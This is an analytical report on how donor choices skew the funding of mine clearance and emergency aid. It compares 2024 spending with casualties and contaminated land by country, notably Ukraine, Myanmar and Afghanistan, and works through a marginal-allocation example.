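# How donor priorities skew the allocation of risk reduction funding

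## How mine clearance and emergency aid are paid for

Risk reduction funding is money that governments, foundations and wealthy individuals give to prevent or limit deaths and injuries. It pays for clearing landmines, for food and shelter in wars and famines and, more recently, for research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The people at risk rarely pay for their own protection, so donors largely choose whom to protect. Outsiders can check those choices best in mine clearance and emergency aid, because researchers in both fields record casualties or needs by country and can compare them with spending.

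### Mine action and its cost

Mine action includes clearing mines and other explosive remnants, teaching people to avoid them, helping victims, destroying stockpiles and campaigning against the weapons' use. The other remnants are shells, grenades, rockets and bombs that failed to explode or that an army left behind. They stay dangerous for decades. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts at least 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and remnants in 2024. Nine in ten of those whose status was known were civilians. The figure rose to 6,929 in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a large demining charity.

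The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), is the standard source on mine action funding. It puts world spending in 2024 at $1.07 billion, of which international donors gave $761 million and affected states spent $306.3 million on their own programmes.

| Activity | 2024, US$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, including programmes that combine it with other work | 571.3 | 75% |
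| Capacity-building (training and equipping national bodies) | 66.3 | 9% |
| Various (coordination, core costs, money that donors did not break down) | 61.1 | 8% |
| Victim assistance | 36.4 | 5% |
| Risk education | 17.2 | 2% |
| Advocacy | 6.3 | 1% |
| Stockpile destruction | 2.4 | under 1% |

The 2% figure understates spending on risk education, because many clearance teams also teach villagers and schoolchildren what to look out for. Projects that included some of this teaching received $346.4 million of the clearance money, but nobody can tell how much of that paid for lessons.

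### One grant, from London to a field

A British grant for Ukraine shows how Britain funds mine clearance. Parliament approves the overall budget of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, and ministers and officials then decide how much goes to mine action and where. In 2023 the FCDO was hiring organisations for the third round of its mine action programme. Its tender notice, *Global Mine Action Programme 3*, offered separate contracts covering up to 11 countries and set the services in advance: clearance, risk education and building up national authorities and operators (the organisations that do the work with donors' money). Operators could bid for one contract or several, alone or with partners, but the ministry had already chosen the countries.

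The ministry advertised the Ukraine contract in June 2023 and awarded it on 4 September to The HALO Trust, a British demining charity. The contract was worth £6.1 million and was due to end on 31 March 2025, the last day of a British financial year (FCDO, 2023). FCDO's *Contract for Supplier Services* is between the foreign secretary and HALO, and the Ukrainian government is not a party. MAG won a larger contract, worth up to £16.975 million for work in several countries, with the same end date and a possible extension of up to two years (FCDO, 2023). In 2024, the programme that included these contracts carried 96% of Britain's mine action money.

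Under international standards maintained by the UN, a national mine action authority in the affected country accredits operators, keeps the register of dangerous areas and assigns tasks, usually through a national mine action centre. Operators can propose sites, which they often know better than the centre does, but they should not decide on their own where to dig.

Surveyors first talk to residents, look up old military records and accident reports, and map where the evidence points to mines and where it does not. Where doubt remains, a team uses detectors to find the edges of the minefield. Deminers then clear what is left. They cut back the vegetation, search the ground with metal detectors and destroy what they find, covering metres a day and often stopping in wet weather, as the Associated Press describes in ABC News' *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away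 funding* (2026). Inspectors then check a sample of the ground, and the authority returns the field to the people who farm it.

Land release includes both survey and clearance, and most of it involves no digging. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, 80% of it through initial surveys based on desk research and interviews. Clearance is slower. Operators cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, or about one mine for every 1,400 square metres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). A donor who funds surveys can therefore return far more land per dollar than one who funds only clearance, provided the surveys are accurate.

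Casualties can influence which fields are cleared much more easily than which countries receive money. If a mine maims a farmer, the national centre can move that field up its list, but it cannot bring in money that a ministry abroad has already tied to another country. Donors call this earmarking. It leaves the choice between countries to people far away rather than to those who know the danger in most detail.

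Most donor money takes the British route, from a ministry to an international charity. International non-governmental organisations received 67% of donors' mine action money in 2024, led by HALO ($106.2 million), MAG ($92.3 million) and Norwegian People's Aid ($83.8 million). UN agencies received 11%. National institutions in the affected countries, which assign fields for clearance, received 5% directly, and local charities received 2%. Both groups also receive money indirectly, through UN agencies and partnerships with the big operators.

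### What the Mine Ban Treaty requires

The country that has mines is legally responsible for clearing them. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, usually called the Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in December 1997 and in force since March 1999, bans mines that are set off by a person. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or unexploded shells and bombs, although the same deminers remove all of them. Membership recently shrank for the first time. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn, citing regional security, which leaves 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, although the text does not allow this.

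Article 5 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member to destroy all anti-personnel mines in the areas it controls as soon as possible, and within ten years of joining. Until then, it must identify, mark and fence off the mined areas to keep civilians out. A state that expects to miss the deadline can ask the other members for an extension of up to ten years. Its request must explain the delay and list the money and equipment it has available. The members decide by a majority of those present and voting. The treaty doesn't limit how many extensions a state can request.

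By late 2025, 32 members still had a clearance deadline running, and 26 of them had been at work for 20 years or more. Thirteen asked for more time between January and October 2025. Chad and Niger are each on their fifth request, and both cite lack of money as one reason. The deadline has become more like a recurring review, which may still be useful because each request requires a government to say publicly what remains to be cleared and what it would cost.

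Article 6 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives every member "the right to seek and receive assistance, where feasible", and requires every member "in a position to do so" to provide it for clearance, victims and risk education. Each donor decides for itself whether it is in that position. The treaty doesn't set an amount, a formula for sharing the cost or a rule for choosing between two countries that both ask. The United States, the largest donor, never joined, so even this loose duty does not bind it. A poor country with minefields therefore has a deadline for clearing them, but the richer members it depends on have no deadline for providing aid and no duty to help any particular country.

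### Emergency aid

Emergency aid is much larger than mine clearance and has a more explicit rule about who should receive it. When a war, drought or earthquake overwhelms a country, the UN's senior relief official there brings UN agencies and charities together to estimate how many people need help and how badly. They use the estimate to write a plan and work out its cost. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) publishes these plans as appeals, one for each crisis, and calculates a worldwide total each year. The 2024 total was a little under $50 billion, and donors supplied roughly half.

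Emergency appeals depend on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. UN members must pay dues towards the organisation's regular budget and its peacekeeping, but very little of that money goes to relief. A donor chooses the crisis, usually the agency, and often the kind of work, such as food in one country or vaccines in another. An agency with a surplus for one emergency generally cannot move it to a worse one without asking the donor. An appeal's coverage is the share of the requested money that donors have provided. Because each donor decides alone, one appeal can end the year almost fully funded while another remains mostly unfunded. UN planners classify mine action under the protection of civilians, so a demining project can appear both in a country's appeal and in the mine action totals.

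Donors accept the principle of impartiality, which holds that aid should follow need alone. The Red Cross movement wrote it into its Fundamental Principles in 1965, which commit its members to be "guided solely" by people's needs and to put the most urgent cases first. The UN General Assembly adopted impartiality as a principle of humanitarian assistance in 1991. In 2003 a group of donor governments meeting in Stockholm agreed to allocate their humanitarian money in proportion to need. The Stockholm promise matters most here because the earlier texts mainly govern how relief workers treat the people in front of them. A nurse can treat every patient impartially in a hospital that exists only because a donor preferred that country. No body enforces the Stockholm promise, but critics can fairly hold donors to it because they made it themselves. Article 6 of the Mine Ban Treaty contains no similar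 promise to allocate money in proportion to need.

### Where the figures come from

Researchers at the International Campaign to Ban Landmines compile the mine action totals from the yearly reports that treaty members must submit to the UN, questionnaires to donors and operators, and aid databases. Nine governments and the Holy See help fund the research. The governments include the United States and Germany, the largest mine action donors of 2024. The Campaign says its funders bear no responsibility for the content. Differences in how donors report their spending are a larger problem. Japan reported $72.1 million for its financial year and $37.4 million for the calendar year 2024, and the survey uses the calendar-year figure. The survey also excludes in-kind help, such as equipment and staff. Saudi Arabia reported in-kind help to clearance in Yemen for 2023 and cash for 2024, so part of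 the threefold rise in Yemen's recorded funding may reflect the switch to cash rather than an increase in aid.

American figures for 2024 are especially uncertain. After the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025, the State Department's usual annual report was not available, and a government shutdown that autumn prevented officials from answering the researchers' questionnaire. The researchers compiled the American total from databases and operators' replies instead, and warn that it may be incomplete. By their count, American funding fell by $111.6 million, while international funding as a whole fell by only $37 million. If about a third of the American drop was due to missing data, international funding did not fall at all in 2024.

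The figures for affected states' own spending are the least reliable. Only six of the 32 treaty members with a clearance deadline gave a figure in their treaty reports, and many governments pay their mine action staff without reporting it. Azerbaijan, which is outside the treaty, accounts for more than a third of the $306.3 million recorded. The total also includes $27.1 million that Germany spent clearing cluster munitions from its own soil. Recorded national spending rose by 35% in a year, and without that rise the world total would have fallen instead of growing by 4%. Comparisons between activities over time are also unreliable, because donors broke down their spending more fully in 2024 than in 2023. Spending listed as "various" fell from $236.7 million to $61.1 million, while spending listed as clearance grew by $169.5 million. The amounts by country and activity are good enough to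 use for a single year, but not to measure small changes from one year to the next.

The main record of emergency aid is OCHA's Financial Tracking Service, a public database of contributions that donors and aid agencies report voluntarily. It covers governments' grants to large agencies well, but has much less data on the money those agencies pass to local partners. It also largely misses spending by the affected country's own government, aid from neighbours and money sent home by relatives abroad. Coverage, the share of the requested amount that has been funded, also depends on the size of the request, which is set partly by the agencies that will spend the money. Planners also reduce requests to what they think donors will give. In June 2025, after the United States cut its aid, OCHA reduced that year's appeal from more than $40 billion to $29 billion, although the crises had not eased.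 Reducing an appeal in this way raises coverage even if donors give no more money.

Records of mine clearance and emergency aid are good enough to show where donors sent their money and roughly where the danger was. The biggest choices, which country and which kind of work to fund, are made first, in ministries far from the minefields and camps. Who makes those choices, and what influences them besides the harm they could prevent?

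## What it means for an allocation to be skewed

An allocation of risk reduction funding is skewed when it differs from the one that would reduce the most risk with the same money, and the difference is due to something other than need, cost or access. Need means the harm that money could prevent in a place, which can be much less than the suffering there. A ministry skews its budget if it clears an ally's minefields before more dangerous ones elsewhere, but not if it stays away from the most dangerous minefields because shelling keeps deminers out.

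### Where the next dollar does most good

Clearance teams usually begin with the mines beside schools, wells and busy paths, then move on to more remote ground. The first million dollars in a country therefore tends to prevent more deaths and injuries than the tenth. Dividing a budget well depends on marginal risk reduction, the harm that the next dollar would prevent in a given place or on a given activity. If the next dollar would prevent more harm in one country than in another, the donor can prevent more harm by moving money to the first. Moving money stops helping when the next dollar would prevent equal harm in every funded country and no more in any unfunded one. The same reasoning applies to choosing between surveys, clearance and risk education within one country.

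Suppose a donor has $10 million for two countries, A and B. Spending x million dollars averts 3√x casualties in A and √x casualties in B. Any given sum averts three times as many casualties in A, but B should still get some of the money, because its first dollars avert more casualties than A's last ones. The next dollar averts casualties at a rate of 3/(2√x) in A and 1/(2√x) in B. These rates match when A receives nine times as much as B, so the best split is $9 million for A and $1 million for B, which averts 10 casualties. An even split averts 8.9, and the reverse split, with $9 million for B, averts 6. Small errors make little difference, since giving A $7.5 million still averts 9.8. Only large departures from the best split are worth arguing about, and real data on mines and famines could not settle arguments about small ones.

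Now suppose that fighting makes work in A cost four times as much, because teams need armoured vehicles and long detours. Each dollar then buys a quarter as much work, so x million dollars averts 3√(x/4) casualties, which is 1.5√x. A's best share falls to about $6.9 million, and the total falls to 5.7 casualties averted. An outsider unaware of the fighting would still recommend $9 million for A and accuse the donor of neglecting it. Following that advice would avert 5.5 casualties, slightly fewer than an even split. Higher costs do not always lower a country's best share. If returns in A diminished much faster, the donor might have to spend more there to get the urgent work done.

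Start-up costs can change the answer even more. If B has no mine action programme, and the donor must spend $2 million on training and equipment before anyone clears a mine, the best choice is to give B nothing. Spending the whole $10 million in A averts 9.5 casualties, while the best split that includes B averts 8.9. An unequal split therefore does not prove that funding is skewed unless researchers also know the cost of the work and whether teams can reach the mined areas. A large gap in spending per casualty between two countries is only a reason to investigate those two things.

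### Underfunding, waste and bad motives

Complaints about aid often confuse skew with other failings, such as underfunding, which means that the total is too small. With only $5 million, the donor in the example should give A $4.5 million and B $0.5 million. That averts 7.1 casualties. More money would avert more, but the allocation is not skewed. Skew can do as much damage as a shortage. If the budget doubled to $20 million and the donor kept the reverse split, it would avert 8.5 casualties, fewer than it could avert with $10 million divided well.

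Money is wasted when it achieves less than it could where it is spent, for instance because an operator overpays for vehicles or surveys the same field twice. If operators in both countries wasted a quarter of their money, the total would fall from 10 to 8.7, but the best split would still be nine to one. Waste in A alone would change the best split, because it would raise the cost of every result there, as fighting does. A donor that moves some money out of A for that reason is responding to cost.

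Skew also does not require bad intentions. Ten donors with $1 million each might all read about the same disaster in B and send their money there without knowing the others' plans. Together they would avert 3.2 casualties instead of 10. Conversely, a government that wants A's support in a trade dispute might give A most of its money and come close to the best split by luck. A donor's selfish motive is therefore not enough to show skew. Researchers have to show that the money would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

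### Rival benchmarks

Preventing the most harm is only one possible aim of aid, and an allocation that looks skewed under that aim can be right under another. The table applies five rules to the same two countries, at the original costs. The extra assumptions are invented, and different ones would give different numbers.

| Rule | Extra assumption | A, $ million | B, $ million | Casualties averted |
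|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most casualties | None | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Worst-off first | B has few people, each in far greater danger | 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Equal appeal coverage | A's planners request $10 million and B's request $30 million | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Finish clearance | $4 million would clear B completely, and A needs far more than the budget | 6 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Greatest economic gain | Clearance adds twice as much income in B as in A for the same money | 2 | 8 | 7.1 |

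The worst-off rule has the strongest moral appeal. In *Can Severity of a Humanitarian Crisis be Quantified?*, Lopez, Nika and colleagues start from the position that responders have an ethical duty to do most where need is greatest. The rule conflicts with the marginal principle when the people in most danger are also the most expensive to reach. A family behind a front line is not to blame for the cost of reaching it, and many people think it unfair to pass it over for that reason. But the money that reaches one such family might have protected ten others, who also did nothing to deserve being left out. Relief workers face this conflict all the time, and no formula resolves it. Most would probably accept some loss in the total to help the worst off, though not the two-thirds loss in the table.

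Equal coverage is a practical standard because anyone can calculate coverage from public records. *Why do governments fund some humanitarian appeals but not others?* (Rost and Clarke, 2025) measures funding as coverage rather than as a sum of money. A good appeal already allows for the number of people in need and the cost of reaching them, so a crisis that has received 20% of its request probably has a better claim to more funding than one that has received 80%. But coverage treats every requested dollar alike, even though the last fifth of one appeal may pay for school repairs while the first fifth of another pays for food. In the example, B's planners could also attract more money by asking for more.

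Article 5 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires countries to finish clearing their mines, however few people live nearby. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, Ecuador had about one hectare of confirmed and suspected minefield left in September 2025 and was asking for its fifth extension. It has the same obligation as Iraq, which has more than 100 square kilometres. On the marginal principle, Ecuador's last hectare could wait as long as it endangers almost nobody. There are still good reasons to finish, since a country can then close its demining programme and stop paying for it, and each completion makes the ban more credible. Completion is not always final, though, as Nigeria, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania all declared themselves finished and later reported mined areas they had not known about.

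Allocating clearance by economic gain would prioritise farmland, roads and ports. Mines make fields unusable and cut people off from water, schools and hospitals, and casualty counts miss this harm when people stay away. A village may lose much of its income because everyone avoids one irrigated field. But this benchmark could neglect a steep track where mines maim herders every year, because the land may be worth almost nothing. It also tends to favour richer districts, since land earns more where people are already better off. Lost income is a harm that clearance can prevent, so economic gain works better as a supplement to casualties than as a replacement.

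### Measuring need

Nobody can observe how much harm the next dollar would prevent, so donors and researchers use substitute measures. The usual ones are casualties and contaminated area in mine action, and counts of people in need and severity scores in emergency aid. AI safety has no agreed substitute.

Casualty counts are the closest measure of the harm donors want to prevent, but they depend on who is recording. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), which appeared in June while researchers were still collecting reports, gave 745 casualties for Myanmar. By November the same researchers had found 1,891. A donor who set a budget in the summer would have seen well under half of the casualties recorded by November in the country with the most casualties in the world. In countries where nobody revisits the count, it presumably stays too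 low.

Casualties also rise and fall with people's movements. ABC News reported that casualties in Syria rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, because civilians were going home after the fall of the Assad government. The mines were already there, but fewer people had been walking over them. The previous year's casualties would have been a poor guide to Syria's need, and the number of people about to return would have been a better one. When a country clears its worst minefields, its casualties will fall, and a donor who follows the count too closely will then cut its funding before the work is done.

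Contaminated area can indicate need before anyone is hurt, but the figure is often little more than a guess. Somalia reported 122.9 square kilometres of anti-personnel mine contamination in its treaty report for 2024 and about 5.4 in answer to a questionnaire, most of it land that also held other munitions. Ukraine's enormous total is a rough estimate because surveyors cannot reach the front. Area also doesn't show how many mines are in the ground or who walks there. Somali teams cleared 0.68 square kilometres in 2024 and found four anti-personnel mines, or one for every 170,000 square metres. The worldwide figure for 2025 was one for every 1,400. Ranking countries by area would favour those that have drawn wide boundaries around suspected land.

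Emergency donors rely on composite scores, which combine many indicators into one number. The best known is the INFORM Severity Index, which grew out of work by UN agencies, the European Commission and donor governments. ACAPS, a Geneva-based group of humanitarian analysts, collects the data and publishes new scores every month. *INFORM Severity Index* (Poljansek, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts rate a crisis on three dimensions: its impact (the area and people affected, displacement and deaths), the conditions people live in, and its complexity (factors such as corruption, insecurity and obstacles to aid). They average impact and conditions, giving conditions twice the weight. That average makes up 70% of the final score, which has a maximum of 5, and complexity makes up the other 30%.

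To rate conditions, analysts place everyone in the affected area on a scale from 1, for people with little or no hardship, to 5, for people facing starvation and death. People at 3 or above count as in need. Half of the rating reflects how many people are in need, and half reflects how concentrated the worst conditions are. For the second half, analysts start at level 5 and work down until they have counted at least 5% of the population. If 4% are at level 5 and another 2% at level 4, the crisis scores 4 on this half. If 5% were at level 5, it would score 5. Poljansek and colleagues consider this too crude and propose a continuous score.

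The complexity rating conflicts with the marginal principle. Blocked roads and attacks on aid workers push a crisis up the index, so if a country's complexity rating rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, its overall score rises by 0.6. In the example of A and B, the same obstacles reduced the amount that A should receive. Both results are defensible, because severity describes how bad a situation is and marginal risk reduction describes how much more money would improve it, but it would be a mistake to read one as the other. Poljansek and colleagues describe the index as only one source of information for decisions, and some donors already adapt the index. Sida, the Swedish aid agency, draws mainly on the numbers of people at each level, and its own allocation index also accounts for how far others are already meeting the need. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund uses the full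 severity score for a third of the index that helps it choose underfunded crises.

The scores are also least reliable where they matter most, in the most severe crises. Data reliability is often low or very low in the two highest severity categories because war keeps assessors out, although Sudan and Myanmar do better than most. The reliability measure is also flawed. It dates each figure from the day analysts entered it, so an old estimate looks recent if someone re-enters it. The index is of little use for mine action. It counts mines only as an obstacle to aid deliveries and leaves out injuries for lack of data, although survivors made up more than two-thirds of recorded mine casualties in 2024.

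Whether donors appear to follow need can depend on which measure of need a study uses. Rost and Clarke found that the number of refugees a country hosts affects how fully donors fund its appeal, while the number of displaced people does not.

### Voters' preferences and the donors' own promise

A donor whose funding is plainly skewed can still claim the right to spend it that way. Governments give away their taxpayers' money, and taxpayers may care more about a neighbouring country, a former colony where they have relatives, or an ally at war. If a parliament approves an aid budget that reflects those attachments, it is unclear why a researcher's estimate of casualties averted should overrule it. In *Determinants of international emergency aid*, Fink and Redaelli (2011) studied aid after 270 natural disasters and concluded that political factors mattered at least as much as humanitarian need.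 They add that agencies which allocate money in this way are not necessarily performing badly, since their choices may well reflect what electorates want.

There is also a practical version of the argument, which I find harder to dismiss than the appeal to democratic rights.

The definition of skew holds the budget fixed, but voters who feel no connection to the recipients may not agree to that budget. Suppose that voters would accept $20 million if half of it went to B, their neighbour, and only $10 million otherwise. The larger budget, split evenly, averts 12.6 casualties, while the smaller one averts 10 at its best split. A donor in that position prevents more harm by splitting the larger budget evenly. This holds only if the claim about voters is true, and ministers have an obvious interest in believing it. Fink and Redaelli suggest that voters' preferences may explain the pattern, which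 is weaker than evidence that voters asked for it.

The reply to the democratic argument is that governments have already committed to fund in proportion to need, at a Stockholm meeting attended by sixteen major donors. The meeting launched the Good Humanitarian Donorship (GHD) initiative, whose members also commit to base their decisions on needs assessments, as the Humanitarian Practice Network's *GHD and funding according to need* explains. The elected governments that claim a mandate for their preferences made this commitment, and they still cite impartiality when they ask warring parties to let aid through. Fink and Redaelli also note a stark contrast between the commitment and how donors give. A government that wants to favour its friends can do so honestly by leaving the initiative or by paying for the favours out of its foreign policy budget.

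Allocating in proportion to need differs slightly from the marginal principle. If A had three times B's need, a proportional split would give A $7.5 million instead of $9 million and avert 9.8 casualties instead of 10, so a donor who kept the Stockholm promise would do almost as well in this case. The promise covers only humanitarian aid from the governments that joined, including mine action when it is part of an emergency response. Private foundations never made the promise, but their funding can be just as skewed, and a critic who wants them to change it has to argue from the harm they could have prevented.

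## Which countries mine action money reaches

Ukraine received $252.4 million from 22 donors in 2024, a third of all international mine action funding, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Iraq came second with $60.8 million, followed by Yemen with $47.1 million, Laos with $32.6 million, Cambodia with $31.8 million and Colombia with $30.8 million. Syria, Afghanistan, Vietnam and Sri Lanka complete the top ten, which received 72% of the money. Another 39 countries and territories shared $139.6 million, and the remaining $71 million went to regional and global work.

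Only 14 countries have been among the top ten recipients since 2020, and seven have been there every year. The 2025 figures are unlikely to look very different, because MAG reports, citing the 2026 edition of the same survey, that money is increasingly concentrated in a few countries at war, while other heavily mined countries get much less.

### Money and casualties

Dividing each country's funding by its casualties gives a rough first test. The first four countries in the table have casualty counts for 2024, the same year as the funding. The other five have preliminary 2025 counts from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, so their ratios mix two years and will probably fall as researchers find more casualties.

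| Country | Money received in 2024, US$ million | Recorded casualties | Year of count | US$ per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 252.4 | 293 | 2024 | 861,000 |
| Afghanistan | 26.9 | 624 | 2024 | 43,000 |
| Syria | 28.6 | 1,015 | 2024 | 28,000 |
| Myanmar | 5.7 | 2,029 | 2024 | 2,800 |
| Yemen | 47.1 | 164 | 2025 | 287,000 |
| Colombia | 30.8 | 136 | 2025 | 226,000 |
| Sudan | 4.5 | 172 | 2025 | 26,000 |
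| Palestine | 7.1 | 319 | 2025 | 22,000 |
| Nigeria | 1.2 | 296 | 2025 | 4,100 |

Myanmar, Syria and Afghanistan had 58% of the world's recorded casualties in 2024 and received 8% of the international funding. Ukraine had under 5% of the casualties but received 20 times as much per casualty as Afghanistan, 30 times as much as Syria and about 300 times as much as Myanmar. Like Ukraine, Yemen and Colombia received more than $200,000 per casualty, far above the rest. Nigeria received less than 0.5% as much money as Ukraine in 2024, though the two countries had similar numbers of casualties in 2025 (296 in Nigeria and a preliminary 275 in Ukraine).

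A 300-fold difference in spending per casualty is large enough to need an explanation, but it does not by itself prove skew, because several other explanations are possible.

### Explanations other than skew

Spending per recorded casualty is about twenty times as high in Ukraine as in Afghanistan. Some of that gap may come from undercounting in Ukraine, because researchers cannot work along the front and armies rarely publish how many of their soldiers step on mines. Some may also come from the funding itself, because warning signs, safety lessons and clearance prevent casualties. To close the gap, however, Ukraine's unrecorded and prevented casualties would have to total about 5,560 in one year, when researchers recorded 6,279 in the whole world. If Ukraine's true figure were twice the recorded one, its spending per casualty would still be ten times Afghanistan's.

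Monitors miss casualties in the poorly funded countries too. UNICEF's *Myanmar Landmine and Explosive Ordnance Incidents Information* (2026) lists 487 civilian casualties in Myanmar for the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total for the year would be under 1,000, compared with the 1,891 casualties of all kinds that the Campaign's researchers found for 2025. Casualties may have dropped, but it seems at least as likely that both counts miss many victims. A full count for Myanmar would widen the gap with Ukraine.

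Lack of access explains more of the gap. Both the army and the militias in Myanmar are laying mines, ABC News reports some contamination in almost two-thirds of the country's townships, and any field that deminers cleared could be mined again within weeks. No donor recorded any clearance money for Myanmar in 2024. If clearance there is impossible, a fair comparison counts only risk education and help for victims, not clearance or the training of national authorities. Ukraine received $6.7 million in grants for those two purposes, or about $23,000 per casualty. Myanmar received $5.7 million in total, or $2,800 per casualty. Accounting for lack of access could therefore reduce the gap from 300-fold to about eightfold. The remaining gap is larger than this, because many of Ukraine's clearance grants also pay for risk education.

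The remaining eightfold gap is harder to excuse. Risk education needs much less access than clearance, and instructors increasingly teach through digital platforms. Donors evidently know this, since they gave Myanmar $2.9 million specifically for risk education, more than they gave any other country except Iraq, which received $7.7 million. Local charities in Myanmar can also draw on a UN-managed emergency fund there, so a route for more money already exists.

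Budgets also lag behind events. Myanmar had 545 casualties in 2022, 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, according to *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*, published by BNI, a network of Myanmar news outlets. Donors who set their 2024 budgets using the 2022 count would have thought they were giving Myanmar about $10,000 per casualty, which is still about an eightieth of Ukraine's rate.

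The same excuse is more plausible for Syria, where the Assad government fell only in December 2024, after donors had committed most of that year's money. Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* (2025) attributes Syria's 1,015 casualties to people returning home after the government fell, but those returns can account for only the last few weeks of 2024. Casualties had been rising since 2022, under a government that many donors would not deal with. The returns explain the 1,602 casualties of 2025 much better, and donors could not have anticipated them when setting their 2024 budgets.

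Some casualties cannot be prevented by any mine action programme. Soldiers and militiamen walk into freshly laid minefields during operations, and poor families collect scrap metal from shells because they need the income. Civilians made up 86% of the world's recorded casualties in 2024, so excluding fighters changes the ratios very little. Myanmar's rate would match Ukraine's only if clearance and teaching could have prevented just seven of its 2,029 casualties, and Afghanistan's only if they could have prevented just 31 of 624.

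The best case for Ukraine's funding is that mines and shells keep farmers off some of the most productive fields in Europe, a loss that casualty counts leave out. At Afghanistan's rate per casualty, Ukraine would have received about $13 million, so the lost farmland would have to justify the other $240 million. If putting a hectare back into cultivation is worth $100 a year for ten years, the money would have to return 2,400 square kilometres to use. That is only about 2% of the land Ukraine suspects is contaminated, but more than twice what all treaty members with clearance deadlines released in 2024. If a hectare is worth five times as much, the target drops to 480 square kilometres, which surveyors could plausibly reach. Afghan farmland also has value, though Afghanistan has reported only 111 square kilometres of mined land.

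Work in Ukraine also costs more, because wages are higher. No published figure compares the cost of a deminer's hour in the two countries, so any adjustment for the difference is a guess.

If Ukraine's true casualties are double the recorded number and a day's work costs three times as much as in Afghanistan, the twentyfold gap shrinks to just over threefold, and farmland could easily account for the rest. The same allowances would leave a fivefold gap with Syria. All of them are generous to Ukraine, and none corrects for anything in Afghanistan's favour. Still, the comparison with Afghanistan does not by itself prove that donors gave Ukraine too much.

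Mine action funding for Afghanistan fell by 60% between 2022 and 2023 and stayed at about $27 million in 2024. Over 2020–2024 the country received 58% less than in the previous five years. The fighting that had kept deminers out of many districts mostly ended in 2021, and surveyors have since gone back to 5,522 villages and found new contamination in 160 of them. Casualties probably fell after the war too, but Afghanistan still had 624 in 2024, more than twice as many as Ukraine. The cut followed the Taliban's return to power in August 2021, and neither cost nor access had worsened in a way that would justify it.

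### Money and contaminated land

Ranking countries by contaminated area gives almost the opposite result. The Campaign sorts treaty members into classes by the area of anti-personnel mine contamination they report, and totals the clearance money each class received. Ukraine received 63% of the money in the top class, so the table shows it separately.

| Reported contamination | Countries that received clearance money | Clearance money, US$ million | Reported area, km² | US$ per km² |
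|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 km² | Ukraine | 182.9 | 105,877 | 1,700 |
| Over 100 km² | Afghanistan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Iraq | 107.2 | 2,795 | 38,000 |
| 20–99 km² | Angola, Chad, Croatia, Mauritania, Sri Lanka | 28.4 | 230 | 124,000 |
| 5–19 km² | Sudan, Tajikistan, Thailand, Yemen, Zimbabwe | 58.3 | 56 | 1 million |
| Under 5 km² | Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Palestine, Senegal, Serbia, Somalia, South Sudan | 55.2 | about 16 | 3.4 million |

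Funding per square kilometre of reported contamination doesn't show which countries are neglected or overfunded. Ukraine receives the least by this measure, and the countries with the least contamination receive about 2,000 times as much. But surveyors cancel almost four-fifths of released land because they find no evidence of mines, so much of the world's reported contamination is probably land that nobody has checked recently. A donor who allocated money by area would cut a country's budget as soon as surveys reduced its reported contamination.

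Ethiopia's estimate of its mined area fell from 726 square kilometres to 125 within a year, mainly because officials gained a more realistic idea of the problem. Surveyors have confirmed contamination in only 3.45 of the remaining square kilometres. If they remove the rest from the estimate, Ethiopia will move from the most contaminated class of countries to the least without clearing any mines. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, 658 of the 823 square kilometres are suspected but not confirmed. Cambodia lists all 424 of its square kilometres as suspected.

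Ukraine's figures are the least stable. It officially reported 35 square kilometres of anti-personnel mine contamination at the end of 2023 and 105,877 in April 2025. The same clearance money works out at $5.2 million per square kilometre using the first figure and $1,700 using the second, so funding per square kilometre is not a sound basis for comparing Ukraine with other countries.

Unusual cases also affect the class totals. Saudi Arabia paid for 84% of Yemen's mine action in 2024, and all of that money went to clearance. Without it, the five countries in the 5–19 class would have received about $19 million instead of $58.3 million. Colombia, which received $30.8 million in total, probably accounts for a large share of the money in the bottom class. The figure for its small contaminated area is provisional because teams have yet to deal with 102 municipalities where officials suspect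 mines.

Some countries with a lot of mined land receive little foreign funding because they can pay for mine action themselves. Türkiye reports 220 square kilometres of mined land, enough to put it in the top class for mined area, and received only $1 million from abroad, but it spent $11.2 million of its own money. Croatia, a member of the European Union, covers 68% of its mine action budget. Donor skew does not meaningfully disadvantage either country, because donor money would partly replace what the government would have spent anyway.

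Chad has limited means to pay for mine clearance itself. It has 78 square kilometres of mined land, the most of any country in the 20–99 square kilometre class, and spent $1.5 million of its own money in 2024. Donors gave it $400,000, all for the emergency after an army ammunition depot blew up and none for clearing minefields. Chad released no land that year.

### Countries that receive almost nothing

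Angola, Chad, Eritrea, Ethiopia and Mauritania are the five countries in sub-Saharan Africa with at least 20 square kilometres of reported contamination. No country in the region was among the ten largest recipients of mine action funding from 2020 to 2024. Somalia came 12th with $59.4 million, Angola 13th with $57.7 million and Zimbabwe 15th with $50.3 million. In 2024, 17 sub-Saharan countries shared $64.4 million, about a quarter of what Ukraine received. Human Rights Watch (2025) singles out the region's treaty members as still struggling to get money from donors.

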